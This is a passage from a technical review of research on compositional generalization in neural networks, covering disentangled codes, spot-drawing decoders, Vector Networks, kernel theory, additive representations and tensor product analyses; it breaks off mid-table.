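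Scalar codes have also improved. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (Baykal, Kandemir and Unal, 2024) restricts each number in the latent to values from a short learned list that all the numbers share. Together with a penalty on total correlation, this beat earlier methods on two measures of disentanglement and improved the reconstructed images. The code is discrete, like a set of symbols, but has only one number in each position. The result counts against the idea that good disentanglement requires vectors, though it doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues on generalization.

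Tests with whole groups of combinations missing are closer to the original problem. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) examines networks that give each object its own vector. One test withholds half the colours of a pill-shaped object, and another withholds half the rotations of a heart. With a training set designed for the purpose, the model could even redraw shapes it had never seen, which suggests that the training data matter as well as the code. In *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (2026), a new design had much lower error than standard decoders at drawing spots in a region missing from training. The paper links this to reusable components in the network's weights, so a wider latent is again not the whole explanation. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (August 2026) still described the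 relationship between disentanglement and compositional generalization as unclear.

### Separate networks for separate attributes

Camposampiero and colleagues tested the value of separation more directly by evaluating more than 5,000 vision models. These networks had labels for every relevant attribute during training, so they did not have to discover the factors. Standard image networks also use wide internal vectors. ResNet-18, one of the smaller designs in the study, summarizes an image in 512 numbers. Most of the networks still had trouble recombining attributes on the harder splits, which suggests that width was not the main obstacle. Pretraining on photographs generally made the results worse, and training for up to 240 times as many steps made little difference.

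The best results came from using a separate network for each attribute, so errors about colour never changed the network for shape. This made the system several times larger, so Camposampiero and colleagues designed a smaller version in which each attribute has its own first layer but most of the remaining network is shared. Errors about colour can change the shared layers but not the first layer for shape. The table gives the percentage of new combinations for which each system got every attribute right.

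| Dataset | Ordinary ResNet-18 | Separate first layers | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 42% | 54% | 71% |
| I-RAVEN, abstract puzzles | 11% | 66% | 76% |
| Cars3D, rendered cars | 34% | 44% | 47% |
| CLEVR, rendered objects | 25% | 54% | 54% |

Across all six datasets, separate first layers raised accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points and made the network only 6% to 16% larger. The gain is evidence that keeping attributes apart helps while the network processes an image, as well as in the final code. Some of the gain from separate networks could come from their extra size, but size is a much less likely explanation for the gain from separate first layers.

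Even so, the separate networks got fewer than half of the new combinations right on Cars3D and little more than half on CLEVR. Most models also had particular trouble with certain pairs of attributes, such as shape and size. Montero and colleagues had found the same with networks that learned without labels.

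## When a population code fails on unseen combinations

Most of the networks described so far had to learn the factors from images, so a poor code could explain some of their failures. Liang, Qian and colleagues ruled this out by writing the code by hand. Montero and colleagues had done something similar with one number per factor, but Liang and colleagues also used population codes, so their experiment directly tests whether more numbers per factor help a network draw new combinations.

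### Drawing a spot

The decoder has to draw a blurred spot at a given position (x, y) in a 28 × 28 pixel image. The training data leave out spots centred in a square block, either in the middle of the image or in a corner, but still include every value of x and every value of y.

Liang and colleagues tried local bumps of activity, the ramp code (a pair of single units), and two more population codes. The one-hot code has 28 units per coordinate and activates only the one that matches the value. Positional encoding typically represents the value with waves of several frequencies.

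With every code, the decoder drew spots accurately outside the block but failed inside it. Some codes still worked just inside the edge, where a new spot overlaps spots from training. Liang and colleagues show pictures for local bumps and ramps, but report the failures of the one-hot and positional codes without pictures.

Liang and colleagues' main decoder was a convolutional network, which reuses the same small filters across the image. *An Intriguing Failing of Convolutional Neural Networks and the CoordConv Solution* (2018) had already reported that such networks have trouble converting between coordinates and images, even in small problems with labelled examples, and that layers with access to pixel coordinates do better. But convolution can't fully explain the failures, because Liang and colleagues got similar ones from fully connected decoders, in which every connection has its own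 weight.

The task also requires more than a new combination. Except near its edges, the block is dark in every training image, so the network has never had to produce bright pixels there. This resembles Marcus's copying example, where the last digit was always 0 in training and the network kept outputting 0 when tested. Convolutional filters reduce the problem because they can draw a spot anywhere once its location is specified. But the decoder must first turn its inputs into a coarse layout of the image, and the weights for the middle of that layout are never trained on a spot there.

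### Remembered images laid over one another

The decoder's mistakes follow a pattern. For a position inside the block, it usually draws several spots, which line up with the correct column or the correct row but lie outside the block. If D(x, y) is the drawing for a position, Liang and colleagues found that for new positions

D(x, y) ≈ D(x, average y) + D(average x, y)

where the averages are taken over the training examples. The drawing is roughly an overlay of remembered images that share either coordinate with the request. They describe this with a similarity score between two positions:

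k = kₓ + kᵧ − kₓkᵧ

Here kₓ is 1 if the two positions have the same x and 0 otherwise, and kᵧ does the same for y. Suppose the request is (14, 14). A training image with its spot at (14, 3) scores 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, one at (3, 14) also scores 1, and one at (3, 5) scores 0. The decoder overlays the images that score 1. A correct drawing needs the score kₓkᵧ, which is 1 only when both coordinates match, but no training image scores 1 on it for this request.

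So the decoder has kept both coordinates, and someone looking at the drawing could often work out the intended position from the rows and columns of the stray spots. But the decoder has combined the coordinates by "or", drawing where either one matches instead of only where both do.

In an earlier paper, *Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?*, Liang, Fiete and Liu (2024) found the same overlays in diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. They also found that when one coordinate varied more than the other in the data, the models did not learn the two independently.

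A network can also overlay images when only one factor varies and there is nothing to combine. Liang and colleagues trained a network to draw a handwritten 4 at any angle except those between 160 and 200 degrees. For the missing angles, it drew a blend of the 4 at 160 degrees and the 4 at 200 degrees. Some of what looks like a failure of composition may therefore be a more general tendency to fill gaps with mixtures of stored images.

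### How the decoder mixes x and y

To see where the separation between x and y breaks down, Liang and colleagues measured it in each layer. They asked how a layer's activity changes when the spot moves slightly in x, and how it changes when the spot moves slightly in y. Each change is a vector with one number per unit. Let gₓₓ and gᵧᵧ be the squared lengths of these two vectors, and let gₓᵧ be their inner product, which is 0 if they are perpendicular. The factorization score is

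1 − |gₓᵧ| / (gₓₓ + gᵧᵧ)

In a layer with two units, if a step in x changes the activity by (1, 0) and a step in y changes it by (0, 1), the inner product is 0 and the score is 1. If the step in y changes it by (1, 1) instead, the score is 1 − 1/(1 + 2), or about 0.67. If both steps have the same effect, the score is 0.5, the lowest possible value.

The score is highest in the hand-built input and falls from layer to layer, as does the accuracy of probes for x and y. The drop was sharpest in shallow networks with the ramp code, which have only a few layers to expand two numbers into 784 pixels. Fully connected decoders lost more of the separation than convolutional ones. The task doesn't require this loss, since a perfectly drawn round spot also scores 1, apart from effects at the edges of the image.

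Liang and colleagues attribute the mixing to the gap in the training data. The inputs fill a complete square of positions, while the training images form a square with a hole in it, so the layers have to warp one shape into the other. They also measured how much each layer stretches or squeezes the space of positions, and found the strongest distortion in the missing region.

This is good evidence that a separated input does not keep later layers separated, but weaker evidence that the mixing causes the overlays. The network that drew the rotated 4 also blended stored images, and its internal codes stayed smooth from layer to layer. The score is also limited because it only compares directions at one point at a time. A layer with the two outputs x² − y² and 2xy scores 1 almost everywhere, although both outputs depend on both coordinates. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a network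 can treat x the same way at every y.

### Building stripes into the network

The first remedy gives each coordinate value its own picture. In the one-hot version, the network learns a 28 × 28 grid of numbers for each value of x and each value of y, 56 in all, and later layers combine the grid for x with the grid for y. The ideal grid for x = 14 is a vertical stripe at column 14. The later layers should draw the spot where this stripe crosses the horizontal stripe for y = 14.

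The grids alone did not solve the problem. Without further constraints, the pattern in each grid broke down in the missing region. Liang and colleagues therefore wrote every grid as a sum of simple patterns,

W = λ₁v₁u₁ᵀ + λ₂v₂u₂ᵀ + …

where each v is a pattern down the rows, each u is a pattern across the columns, and λ is the strength of their product. They added two penalties to the usual drawing error. The entropy penalty favours grids in which one or a few of these products do nearly all the work, which makes the grid low-rank. The variance penalty favours patterns v and u that are nearly flat.

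They compared the results with each penalty alone, both together and neither.

- With no penalty, the network had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on new ones.
- The entropy penalty helped only marginally with new positions.
- The variance penalty helped a lot, but made familiar positions worse.
- Both penalties together gave the lowest error on new positions and kept the error on familiar ones low.

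A small example suggests why low rank alone did so little. A full stripe down four rows has the row pattern (1, 1, 1, 1), and a stripe with a hole in the middle has (1, 0, 0, 1). Each is a single product of a row pattern and a column pattern, so the entropy penalty does not favor the full stripe. The variance penalty does, because the entries of (1, 1, 1, 1) are all equal.

With both penalties, the network also drew spots correctly in a missing corner, where training examples do not surround the gap. But the flatness penalty nearly builds in the answer, that a value of x means the same thing at every height in the image. This assumption is sensible for positions, but the designer supplied it, so Marcus could make the same complaint here as about networks that share weights across the digits of a number.

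### Training on stripes

The second remedy changes the data instead of the network. Liang and colleagues added images of single stripes: a vertical stripe for each value of x, with y set to −1 to mark it as absent, and a horizontal stripe for each value of y. For an image 28 pixels wide, that makes 56 stripes.

A network trained only on stripes drew a plus sign when given both coordinates, including in the missing corner, although no training image had two coordinates. Once the training set included some spots from outside the corner, the network drew proper spots in the corner too. Units in its early layers responded in stripes, and units in later layers responded to small regions.

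Simple arithmetic can turn stripes into a spot. If each stripe has brightness 1, their sum is 2 where they cross, 1 elsewhere on the stripes and 0 everywhere else. If the next layer subtracts 1 and sets negative values to 0, as standard units can, only the crossing remains. The same operation works for every pair of coordinates, so the network doesn't have to learn each pair. The stripes also run through the region that spots leave dark, so every pixel lights up at some point in training.

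Adding stripes to the training data greatly reduced the number of images that networks needed to place the spot correctly 90% of the time. For images of width N, this number grew roughly as N³ when networks trained only on spots. With stripes, it grew in proportion to N, at about 2N stripes and 7N spots, or 252 images for N = 28.

This comparison has two weaknesses. Liang and colleagues judged accuracy by the position of the most intense pixel, so a plus sign in the right place counts as a success. Also, if enough spots alone can raise accuracy in the missing region to 90%, the earlier failures there were not inevitable and depended partly on the amount of data.

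The exponent also varies between studies. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose*, had already tried stripes with diffusion models, and the data needed to reach 60% accuracy fell from about N² to about N. Stripes alone were not enough, because the models drew only one of the two stripes. In another test, the training data contained no x or y between 13 and 19. When given a new x with a familiar y, the model got y right and x wrong. It could use the coordinates independently but could not fill in missing values, and adding stripes for those values largely fixed this.

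At the time, the researchers concluded that stripes led the model to form separate codes for x and y. The newer experiment changes that interpretation, because its networks received separate codes from the start and still needed the stripes. According to Liang and colleagues, the stripes train the networks to turn each factor into pixels.

It is hard to see an equivalent for colour and shape, since nobody can draw red without giving it some shape. A more practical option is to vary one factor at a time from a standard example. *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (2026) proves that a generative model of the kind it studies can generate unseen combinations after training on such data. If ten factors each had a standard setting and one alternative, the model could learn to generate all 1,024 combinations from 11 kinds of example.

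### Vector Networks

In *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks*, Niclas Pokel and Benjamin Grewe look for the remedy in the weights. An ordinary layer applies the same weight matrix to every input. A Vector Network layer has a library of small reusable pieces, called weight atoms, and assembles a matrix from a few of them for each input:

W(x) = g₁u₁s₁ᵀ + g₂u₂s₂ᵀ + …

Each atom is the product of two vectors, an input pattern s and an output pattern u, and g is how strongly the network uses that atom. The vectors in the name are s and u, which are parts of weights, whereas the vectors in Yang and colleagues' proposal are codes for concepts such as colour.

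To choose the strengths, the layer minimizes

½‖x − Sg‖² + λ‖g‖₁ + ½‖h − Ug‖²

S and U contain all the input and output patterns. The first term is the error in rebuilding the layer's input x from the chosen atoms. The second is a penalty that sets most strengths to exactly zero. The third is the mismatch with h, a target from the layer above. The network sweeps up and down its layers until the strengths settle, and learning then changes only the atoms in use.

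The network passes Ug to the next layer and never multiplies its input by W(x), so the strengths also serve as a sparse code for the input. The difference between choosing weights and choosing a code is therefore partly a difference in how we describe the network.

Pokel and Grewe reproduced the failure on spots. Convolutional decoders had much higher error in the missing block than at familiar positions, and the difference grew with more layers. For a Vector Network with three layers, the error was only 7% higher at new positions than at familiar ones. When the missing positions formed a ring, the error there was 4% higher for a Vector Network and more than four times as high for a convolutional network.

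They also compared input codes, which is relevant to choosing between one number and several. The table gives the error for drawing two spots at once, in units of 0.00001.

| Input code | Sparse autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | Vector Network, 1 layer | Vector Network, 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number per coordinate | 1,810 | 142 | 104 | 6.6 |
| One-hot, 56 numbers | 476 | 55 | 30 | 7.4 |
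| Local bumps, 56 numbers | 437 | 48 | 29 | 6.9 |
| Waves, 56 numbers | 42 | 24 | 6.3 | 5.5 |

For the first three designs, every population code beat the pair of single numbers by a factor of about 3 to 40. For the three-layer Vector Network, the choice of code made hardly any difference. So more numbers per factor can help a decoder that handles the task poorly, but a better decoder may not need them.

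Other results are harder to interpret. The main text presents the Vector Network as more accurate than a hand-built decoder that multiplies a pattern for x by a pattern for y. But for a single spot in the missing region, a table in the appendix lists an error of 0.00002 for the hand-built decoder and 0.004 for a Vector Network. The table also lists a smaller error for that Vector Network with two spots than with one, which is odd and may indicate a misprint. The hand-built decoder did much worse with two spots because it pairs each x with each y and so draws four spots.

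It is also puzzling that a Vector Network can draw inside the missing block at all. Its learning rule changes the atoms that make up the output only to fit training images, which are dark in that block. Pokel and Grewe write that the network learns "some form of a reusable decomposition". Some versions had hand-built parts, but the network still generalized as the researchers removed them one at a time.

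Results on three further benchmarks were mostly favourable. Vector Networks trained on single forces, such as gravity or drag, predicted the motion of bodies under several forces better than the alternatives did. When trained on single handwritten digits, they redrew overlaid digits with roughly a tenth of the error of ordinary autoencoders. However, this task suits them, because overlaying digits means adding images together and the network's output is a weighted sum of atoms.

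On the third benchmark, the networks trained on simple curves such as sine waves and had to redraw complicated mixtures of them. On the hardest mixtures, a transformer had about a third of the Vector Network's error, and Mamba, another sequence model, had about a fifth. The ranking reversed when the researchers hid part of each curve. This comparison was uneven, because only the Vector Network used a procedure that repeatedly filled in the hidden part, while the others received zeros in its place. The Vector Network's main practical drawback is speed, since it has to settle on its strengths again for every input.

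### Reading a factor and drawing it

The failures on spots are consistent with the gains that Yang and colleagues found from vector codes, because the two studies tested different abilities. Yang and colleagues measured how well a simple probe could read factors from a code. The hand-built codes for spots would do extremely well on that test, as the true factor values did when Yang and colleagues used them as a code. With the ramp code, a probe can read x from a single unit whatever y is, so a probe trained only outside the block would work just as well inside it. With the one-hot code, a probe can multiply each unit by its position and add the results. A probe can therefore read the factors from a code even when a decoder that receives the same code draws stray spots.

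The splits differed as well. Yang and colleagues held out combinations at random, while Liang and colleagues removed a whole region.

Reading an image is sometimes no easier than drawing one. In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) trained encoders on realistic computer-generated scenes with animals and backgrounds, then tested them on new combinations. All the encoders were almost perfect on familiar combinations. The table shows how often they got everything right on new ones.

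| New combination | Encoders trained on labels | Encoder trained to redraw images |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | below 1% | 8% |
| Animal and texture | 53% and 65% | 56% |
| Two animals | 98% and 96% | 99.9% |

The animals in these images never overlapped, so each pixel depended on at most one of them. The easy case therefore resembles the floors and walls in Montero and colleagues' experiments. Encoders pretrained on large image collections did better on the harder combinations.

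Brady and colleagues also improved the results without more data by training a decoder that limits how much different concepts interact in each pixel. For each new image, they searched for the code that would make this decoder reproduce it. For new backgrounds, they also used the decoder to generate images of new combinations and trained the encoder on them. According to their theory, this approach can be easier because a designer can require a decoder to keep concepts mostly separate without knowing what the new images look like. The matching requirement for an encoder depends on the shape of the set of all possible images, including the unseen ones. The ordinary decoders in the spot experiments did not have this constraint.

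### Beyond two coordinates

A spot has only two factors, both positions, and each corresponds to one direction in the image, so a stripe can represent a single factor. Shape and colour do not correspond to directions in an image, and sentences have no pixels. The decoders were also small, with about 300,000 weights, and had not been pretrained on other images. Liang and colleagues do not claim that their remedies apply universally, and they leave transformers, large diffusion models and standard image datasets to future work.

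*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) compares four image generators on more varied material: simple shapes, Shapes3D, photographs of faces and synthetic videos. The held-out combinations differ from the nearest training example in one or two factors. The paper emphasizes using a continuous training objective rather than one based on predicting discrete codes. The decoders in the spot experiments already had a continuous objective, the squared error of each pixel, so a continuous objective alone is not enough to fill a missing block.

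## Which arrangements of vectors allow recombination

The decoders that failed to draw spots had separate codes for x and y, so separate codes alone are not enough for recombination. Several theories address what else a network needs, and most start from addition. Suppose a network has to learn a number for each of four objects but is trained on only three.

| | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 2 | 5 |
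| Red | 4 | ? |

Changing the circle to a square adds 3, and changing blue to red adds 2. If these effects add, the red square gets 5 + 4 − 2 = 7.

Now suppose the number is 1 if an object is both red and square, and 0 otherwise. The three training cells all contain 0, so the same rule predicts 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, but the correct answer is 1. The training data don't determine the correct answer, because three zeros also fit the rule that the answer is always 0. The spot decoders, which overlaid images that matched on one coordinate, had to solve a problem of this kind at every pixel.

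### Sums of familiar parts

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, worked out which tasks are within reach of kernel models. In these models the internal code stays fixed, and training adjusts only a final layer that takes a weighted sum of it. Very wide networks behave much like kernel models under certain conditions, even when all their layers train. The output for an input x is

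f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the training inputs, K measures how similar two codes are, and training sets the weights a.

Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. A held-out red square never shares both its parts with a training example. Its output is therefore a constant, plus a contribution from the red training examples, plus a contribution from the square ones. With the constant folded into either term, this gives

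f(red, square) = f₁(red) + f₂(square)

Combinations in the training set have a third term, f₁₂, for the pair itself. That term lets the model fit any training data, including "both red and square", but it is missing for new pairs. With three or more parts, the model can also use terms for smaller groups of parts that occurred together in training.

Some tasks that look alike fall on different sides of this line. From A > B and B > C, a kernel model can infer A > C, because it can give each item a score and subtract one from the other. It can't infer in the same way that two items belong to the same group. Suppose A and B form one group and D and E another. For new pairs,

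f(A, B) + f(D, E) = f(A, E) + f(D, B)

since both sides contain the same four terms. The two outputs on the left should be high, for "same", and the two on the right should be low, which is impossible.

A third task has a context and two features, and the context determines which feature matters. The model can succeed on new pairs of features if it has seen every feature in every context. It needs one term that combines the context with the first feature and another that combines it with the second, and each term is zero when its feature is irrelevant. The model would fail on new pairings of context and feature.

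### Solvable tasks that still go wrong

Even when a sum would solve the task, training may not find the right one. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's examples, a model learns to add two numbers between −4 and 4, but every training pair includes a 0. It is trained on 3 + 0 and 0 + 2, then tested on 3 + 2. Suppose 40% of the code's strength represents the first number, 40% the second and 20% the pair. In training, the first number is 3 only when the second is 0, so the answer can be learned from either "3" or "3 with 0". Training splits it between them in proportion to their strengths, 0.4 to 0.2. Only the part learned from single numbers carries over to new pairs, so the model answers about 3.3 instead of 5.

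Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. For sets of numbers that average zero, the model's answers to new sums are the correct ones multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where S is the strength of each single number and p is how many numbers appear with every possible partner in training. With S = 0.4, m is 0.67 for p = 1 and 0.86 for p = 3. The leak disappears only at S = 0.5, when the code gives no strength to pairs, but then the model can't learn "both red and square" even from examples. The mixed brain codes described earlier involve a similar compromise. Depth makes it worse in networks with random weights. As standard layers accumulate, the full combination takes over the code, and in the limit the network becomes a lookup table.

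Models can fail the context task by learning a shortcut. In the hardest version of the task, one kind of feature pair never appears in training, so the context alone predicts the answer two-thirds of the time. A model can rely on the context and memorize the exceptions, but this gives the wrong answer for every held-out pair. Each kernel model got either all of the new cases right or none, depending on details such as its depth. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this sensitivity could explain why studies of disentangled codes disagree so much.

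They then tested ordinary image networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, with every layer trained. The inputs were handwritten digits or small photographs placed side by side, and each image category stood for a part. A sum of familiar parts predicted the networks' outputs well. Answers to new addition problems were too small, as expected from the leak, and larger training sets reduced the error. Moving the digits further apart also helped the convolutional networks, whose small filters mix neighbouring digits. On the hardest context task, the networks did worse than chance.

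These results fit the theory's qualitative predictions, but the theory gives no numerical bounds for such networks. The tests also used only tasks that a sum can solve, so they don't show that a network that changes its code during training would fail at the same-group task. Lippl and Stachenfeld acknowledge that other ways of learning might overcome the limits.

### When an additive code is enough

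So far the sums have been outputs, but a representation can also be a sum, with the vector for a red square equal to a vector for red plus a vector for square. Uselis and colleagues (2025) proved that a linear classifier using such representations can learn to recognize every colour and shape in every combination after training on only two combinations for each colour and each shape. For 10 colours and 10 shapes, that is 20 of the 100 combinations.

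The proof assumes that the vectors for the values are as independent as possible, which takes 2n − 1 dimensions for two concepts with n values each. The training cells also have to be connected through shared values. If red and blue appeared only as squares and circles, and green and yellow only as triangles and stars, a classifier could use shape to tell the two groups of colours apart.

An additive code of this kind guarantees success, but other arrangements might succeed as well. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* summarizes a similar guarantee for generating images, a theorem by Lachapelle and colleagues about decoders that compute a separate image for each factor and add the images up. If such a decoder matches the true images throughout training, it also matches them for every recombination of the same factor values. This design suits floor and wall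 colours but not shape and position. Brady and colleagues allow some interaction between factors, but they warn that even their more general assumptions may not describe real data.

Networks do not automatically learn additive codes. Uselis and colleagues trained image classifiers from scratch on different fractions of the possible combinations and found roughly three stages.

| Combinations in training | Can a probe read the concepts? | Is the code additive? | Accuracy on new combinations |
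|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Poorly | No | Chance |
| 25% to 75% | Almost perfectly | Partly | 60% to 80% |
| Over 75% | Almost perfectly | Mostly (R² above 0.8) | Over 90% on most datasets |

The probes in the second column had access to all the combinations, so their success shows that the information was present, but it doesn't show that a classifier could find it from the training cells. Additivity and accuracy rose together, as one would expect from the theorem, although more varied training could have improved each separately.

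Uselis and colleagues also report that four times as many images of the same combinations barely helped, with accuracy still 60% to 80% lower on new combinations. In that test, however, each value occurred with only one partner. If every red object is a square and every square is red, no number of images can show whether the label "red" refers to the color or the shape. The test is therefore a poor guide to the effect of more data when the combinations are at least partly mixed.

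### When an additive code is necessary

A necessary condition is one that every successful code has to meet. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, derive such conditions from three requirements:

- Divisibility: for every combination, there is some vector that the readout would classify as that combination.
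- Transferability: a readout trained on any permitted training set classifies all combinations correctly.
- Stability: readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

Transferability implies divisibility. These requirements provably imply that the code must be additive and that changes in different concepts must be at right angles to each other.

Two small codes show where the right angles come from. Both are additive, but the second is slanted.

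| Object | Upright code | Slanted code |
|---|---|---|
| Green circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Red circle | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Green square | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Red square | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

Suppose we train a linear colour readout on every example except the green square. Standard training approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. In both codes, the red circle is the red example closest to the green circle, so the boundary lies halfway between the two circles, where the first number is 0.5. The green square falls on the green side of this boundary in the upright code but on the red side in the slanted code, where the readout misclassifies it.

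A better boundary exists for the slanted code. Subtracting the second number from the first gives 1 for both red objects and 0 for both green ones. But training doesn't find this boundary from these three examples. The need for right angles therefore comes from how the readout learns, and a different learning rule might not require them.

Additivity follows mainly from stability, the requirement that every permitted training set produce the same readout. Stability places every combination on the edge of the margin, so all red objects get the same colour score whatever their shape. Switching the colour therefore always shifts the vector by the same amount.

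The proof rests on some demanding assumptions:

- Each concept has only two values.
- The readout is linear, and it learns by gradient descent on the usual classification loss, cross-entropy.
- The encoder stays fixed while the readout trains on different sets.
- Stability is exact.
- The permitted training sets are either all sets containing one more than half of the combinations, or all sets made up of one combination and those that differ from it in a single concept. With ten concepts, these sets contain 513 or 11 of the 1,024 combinations.

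The converse also holds under the same assumptions, so an additive code with right angles is necessary and sufficient. A tensor product code with perpendicular roles meets this condition if we treat each role as a concept and its fillers as that concept's values.

Without stability, the conclusion fails. Uselis and colleagues construct codes in which linear readouts classify every combination correctly, although the best additive approximation has an R² of only 0.32. They also point out that a real encoder trains once, on one dataset, and doesn't have to work for every permitted set. So "requires" in their title applies to a strict kind of generalization, and a network can get every new combination right without this geometry. The result also covers only reading concepts from a code, not drawing from it, and the decoders failed with the ramp code for spots even though that code is additive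 and has right angles.

Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, gives a necessary and sufficient condition for provable compositional generalization, without reference to geometry. The network's chain of computations must match the structure of the task, and each internal component must carry what the training data require and nothing redundant. Li checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. Because the condition concerns provable generalization, much like the guarantee that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, a network that fails the condition may still pass a particular test.

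### How many dimensions a concept needs

Uselis and colleagues prove that linear readouts for k concepts need a code with at least k dimensions. For example, three straight boundaries divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three yes-or-no concepts have eight combinations.

The minimum does not depend on how many values each concept has. Suppose a single number c represents hue, with values from 1 to 5, and the readout gives hue j a score of 2jc − j². When c = 3, hues 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8, so the correct hue has the highest score. One number per concept can therefore be enough, as in Yang and colleagues' test of the true factor values.

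But in this code the neighbouring hues come close to winning. A stricter demand is that each readout give one fixed score whenever its value is present and another fixed score whenever it is absent. For n values per concept, this takes at least

1 + k(n − 1)

dimensions. Ten concepts with 20 values each would need 191 dimensions instead of 10. Lippl and Stachenfeld's assumption about similarity has a comparable cost. It makes all the values of a concept equally unlike one another, and three points can be equally far apart in a plane but not on a line. In general, n such values need n − 1 dimensions, so their theorem covers a code with one unit per value but not a single number for hue.

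A concept with n values may thus need between 1 and n − 1 dimensions, depending on how distinct the values have to be. This gives some support to vector-based codes for categories such as kinds of animal, but much less for sizes or positions, where neighbouring values are similar. Extra dimensions make a suitable arrangement possible, but neither bound guarantees that training will produce it.

### Measurements on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

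Uselis and colleagues looked for this geometry in three families of pretrained image encoders. CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with captions, and DINO learned from images alone. To estimate the vector for "red", they averaged the codes of all images containing something red. They then checked how well sums of such averages reproduced each image's code, counting only the directions that trained probes use.

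The sums had an R² of 0.4 to 0.6 on three datasets, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline, so the codes are partly additive. The remaining variation was spread over many directions, with no obvious structure.

The measure of angle was the absolute cosine between directions, which is 0 at a right angle and 1 for parallel directions. It averaged 0.09 to 0.12 between different concepts and about 0.54 within the same concept. An untrained encoder averaged 0.32 between concepts, so training seems to bring the directions closer to right angles. But random directions in large codes are also nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.03 in 768 dimensions, the size of some of these codes.

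For most concepts with ordered values, four or fewer dimensions captured 95% of the variation, and often one or two were enough. The six sizes in dSprites needed one dimension, and the ten vertical positions in MPI3D needed four. Unordered categories needed more, as one would expect if their values have to be about equally distinct.

Encoders with more additive codes also did better on new combinations, as measured by probes trained on a tenth of the combinations. The relationship held for training shares from 0.1% to 99.9%, and when CLIP's text encoder supplied the readouts instead of trained probes. This is evidence that additivity correlates with success outside the idealized setting of the proof. But the encoders also differ in size and training data, which could improve both additivity and accuracy, and nobody changed an encoder's geometry to test whether its accuracy would change.

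### Homomorphism error

A whole can depend on its parts in ways other than addition. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, propose a measure that allows for this. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves operations, so that combining two things and then mapping the result is the same as mapping each and then combining. Applied to a network, this means that some operation ⋆ should satisfy

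code("jump twice") ≈ code("jump") ⋆ code("twice")

An and Du train a small model to act as ⋆ and call its average squared error the homomorphism error.

An and Du tested the measure on small transformers that learned to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Adding up to 15 meaningless words to the training commands raised the error for modifiers such as "twice" from about 0.002 to 0.012, while accuracy on new commands fell from about 47% to 42%. Across the noise levels, a curve based on the error accounted for 73% of the variation in average accuracy. They then added the error to the training objective as a penalty, which lowered the error and raised accuracy by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.023).

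Unlike the comparison of pretrained encoders, the penalty is an intervention, but it is unclear what it changed. An and Du define the code for "jump twice" as the average of the codes for "jump" and "twice" in the command, rather than taking it from a separate part of the network. In the training version, ⋆ receives both of those codes, so if it averaged them, the error would be zero in any network, however badly the network generalized. A network could also reduce the error by making its vectors shorter, because the error is a squared distance.

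The training commands in the noise experiments contained at most two actions, while the test commands contained 5 to 12. The accuracy scores therefore mostly reflect how well the networks handled longer commands rather than missing pairings.

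## Whether trained networks form symbolic structure in their vectors

The theories in the last section describe codes that would let a network recombine what it has learned. Ordinary training doesn't require any of these codes, because it favours only correct outputs, which a network might produce from vectors with no recognizable structure. McCoy and colleagues examined trained networks for such structure, and their results bear on an old dispute about what a successful network would prove.

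### Three views of a successful network

Eliminativists think that if networks without symbols can do what people do, psychology can drop symbols from its theories. They regard symbolic theories as "occasionally useful but often misleading", a phrase that McCoy and colleagues quote. Implementationalists, who include Fodor, Pylyshyn and Marcus, think that a network that can do what people do must contain a symbol system. In 1988, Smolensky proposed a position between these two, called limitivism. On this view, networks approach symbol systems in some limit but in practice only approximate them, so symbols help to explain what a network does, although no symbolic description of it is exactly true.

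All three views allow for a network that gets everything right, so correct answers can't settle which view is true, but the network's vectors might. An implementationalist should expect a symbolic description to fit the vectors exactly, a limitivist should expect a close fit with some deviations, and an eliminativist should expect the description to be a poor guide to what the network does.

### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

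The method of McCoy and colleagues, called DISCOVER, replaces the part of a network that produces its vectors with a tensor product formula and checks whether the network still works. For a network that reverses lists of letters, there are four steps:

1. Train the network and record the vector that its encoder produces for each list.
2. Choose the fillers and roles. Here the fillers are the letters, and the roles might be positions counted from the left.
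3. Fit a TPR. Each letter and each role gets a vector, and training adjusts these until the sum of their products, after one linear transformation, is as close as possible to the recorded vector.
4. Give the TPR's vector to the network's decoder, which has never trained on it, and count how often it produces the whole list correctly.

The linear transformation allows for stretching and rotation, which another layer of the network could easily undo. A TPR still can't fit just any set of vectors. With positions counted from the left, for example, it has to satisfy

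code(Q M Z) − code(Q S) + code(V S) = code(V M Z)

because the parts for Q in first place and S in second place cancel.

The choice of roles is a hypothesis about how the network keeps track of order. These are the five schemes that the researchers tried, applied to the list Q M Z C:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| From the right | 4th | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
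| Both directions | 1st and 4th | 2nd and 3rd | 3rd and 2nd | 4th and 1st |
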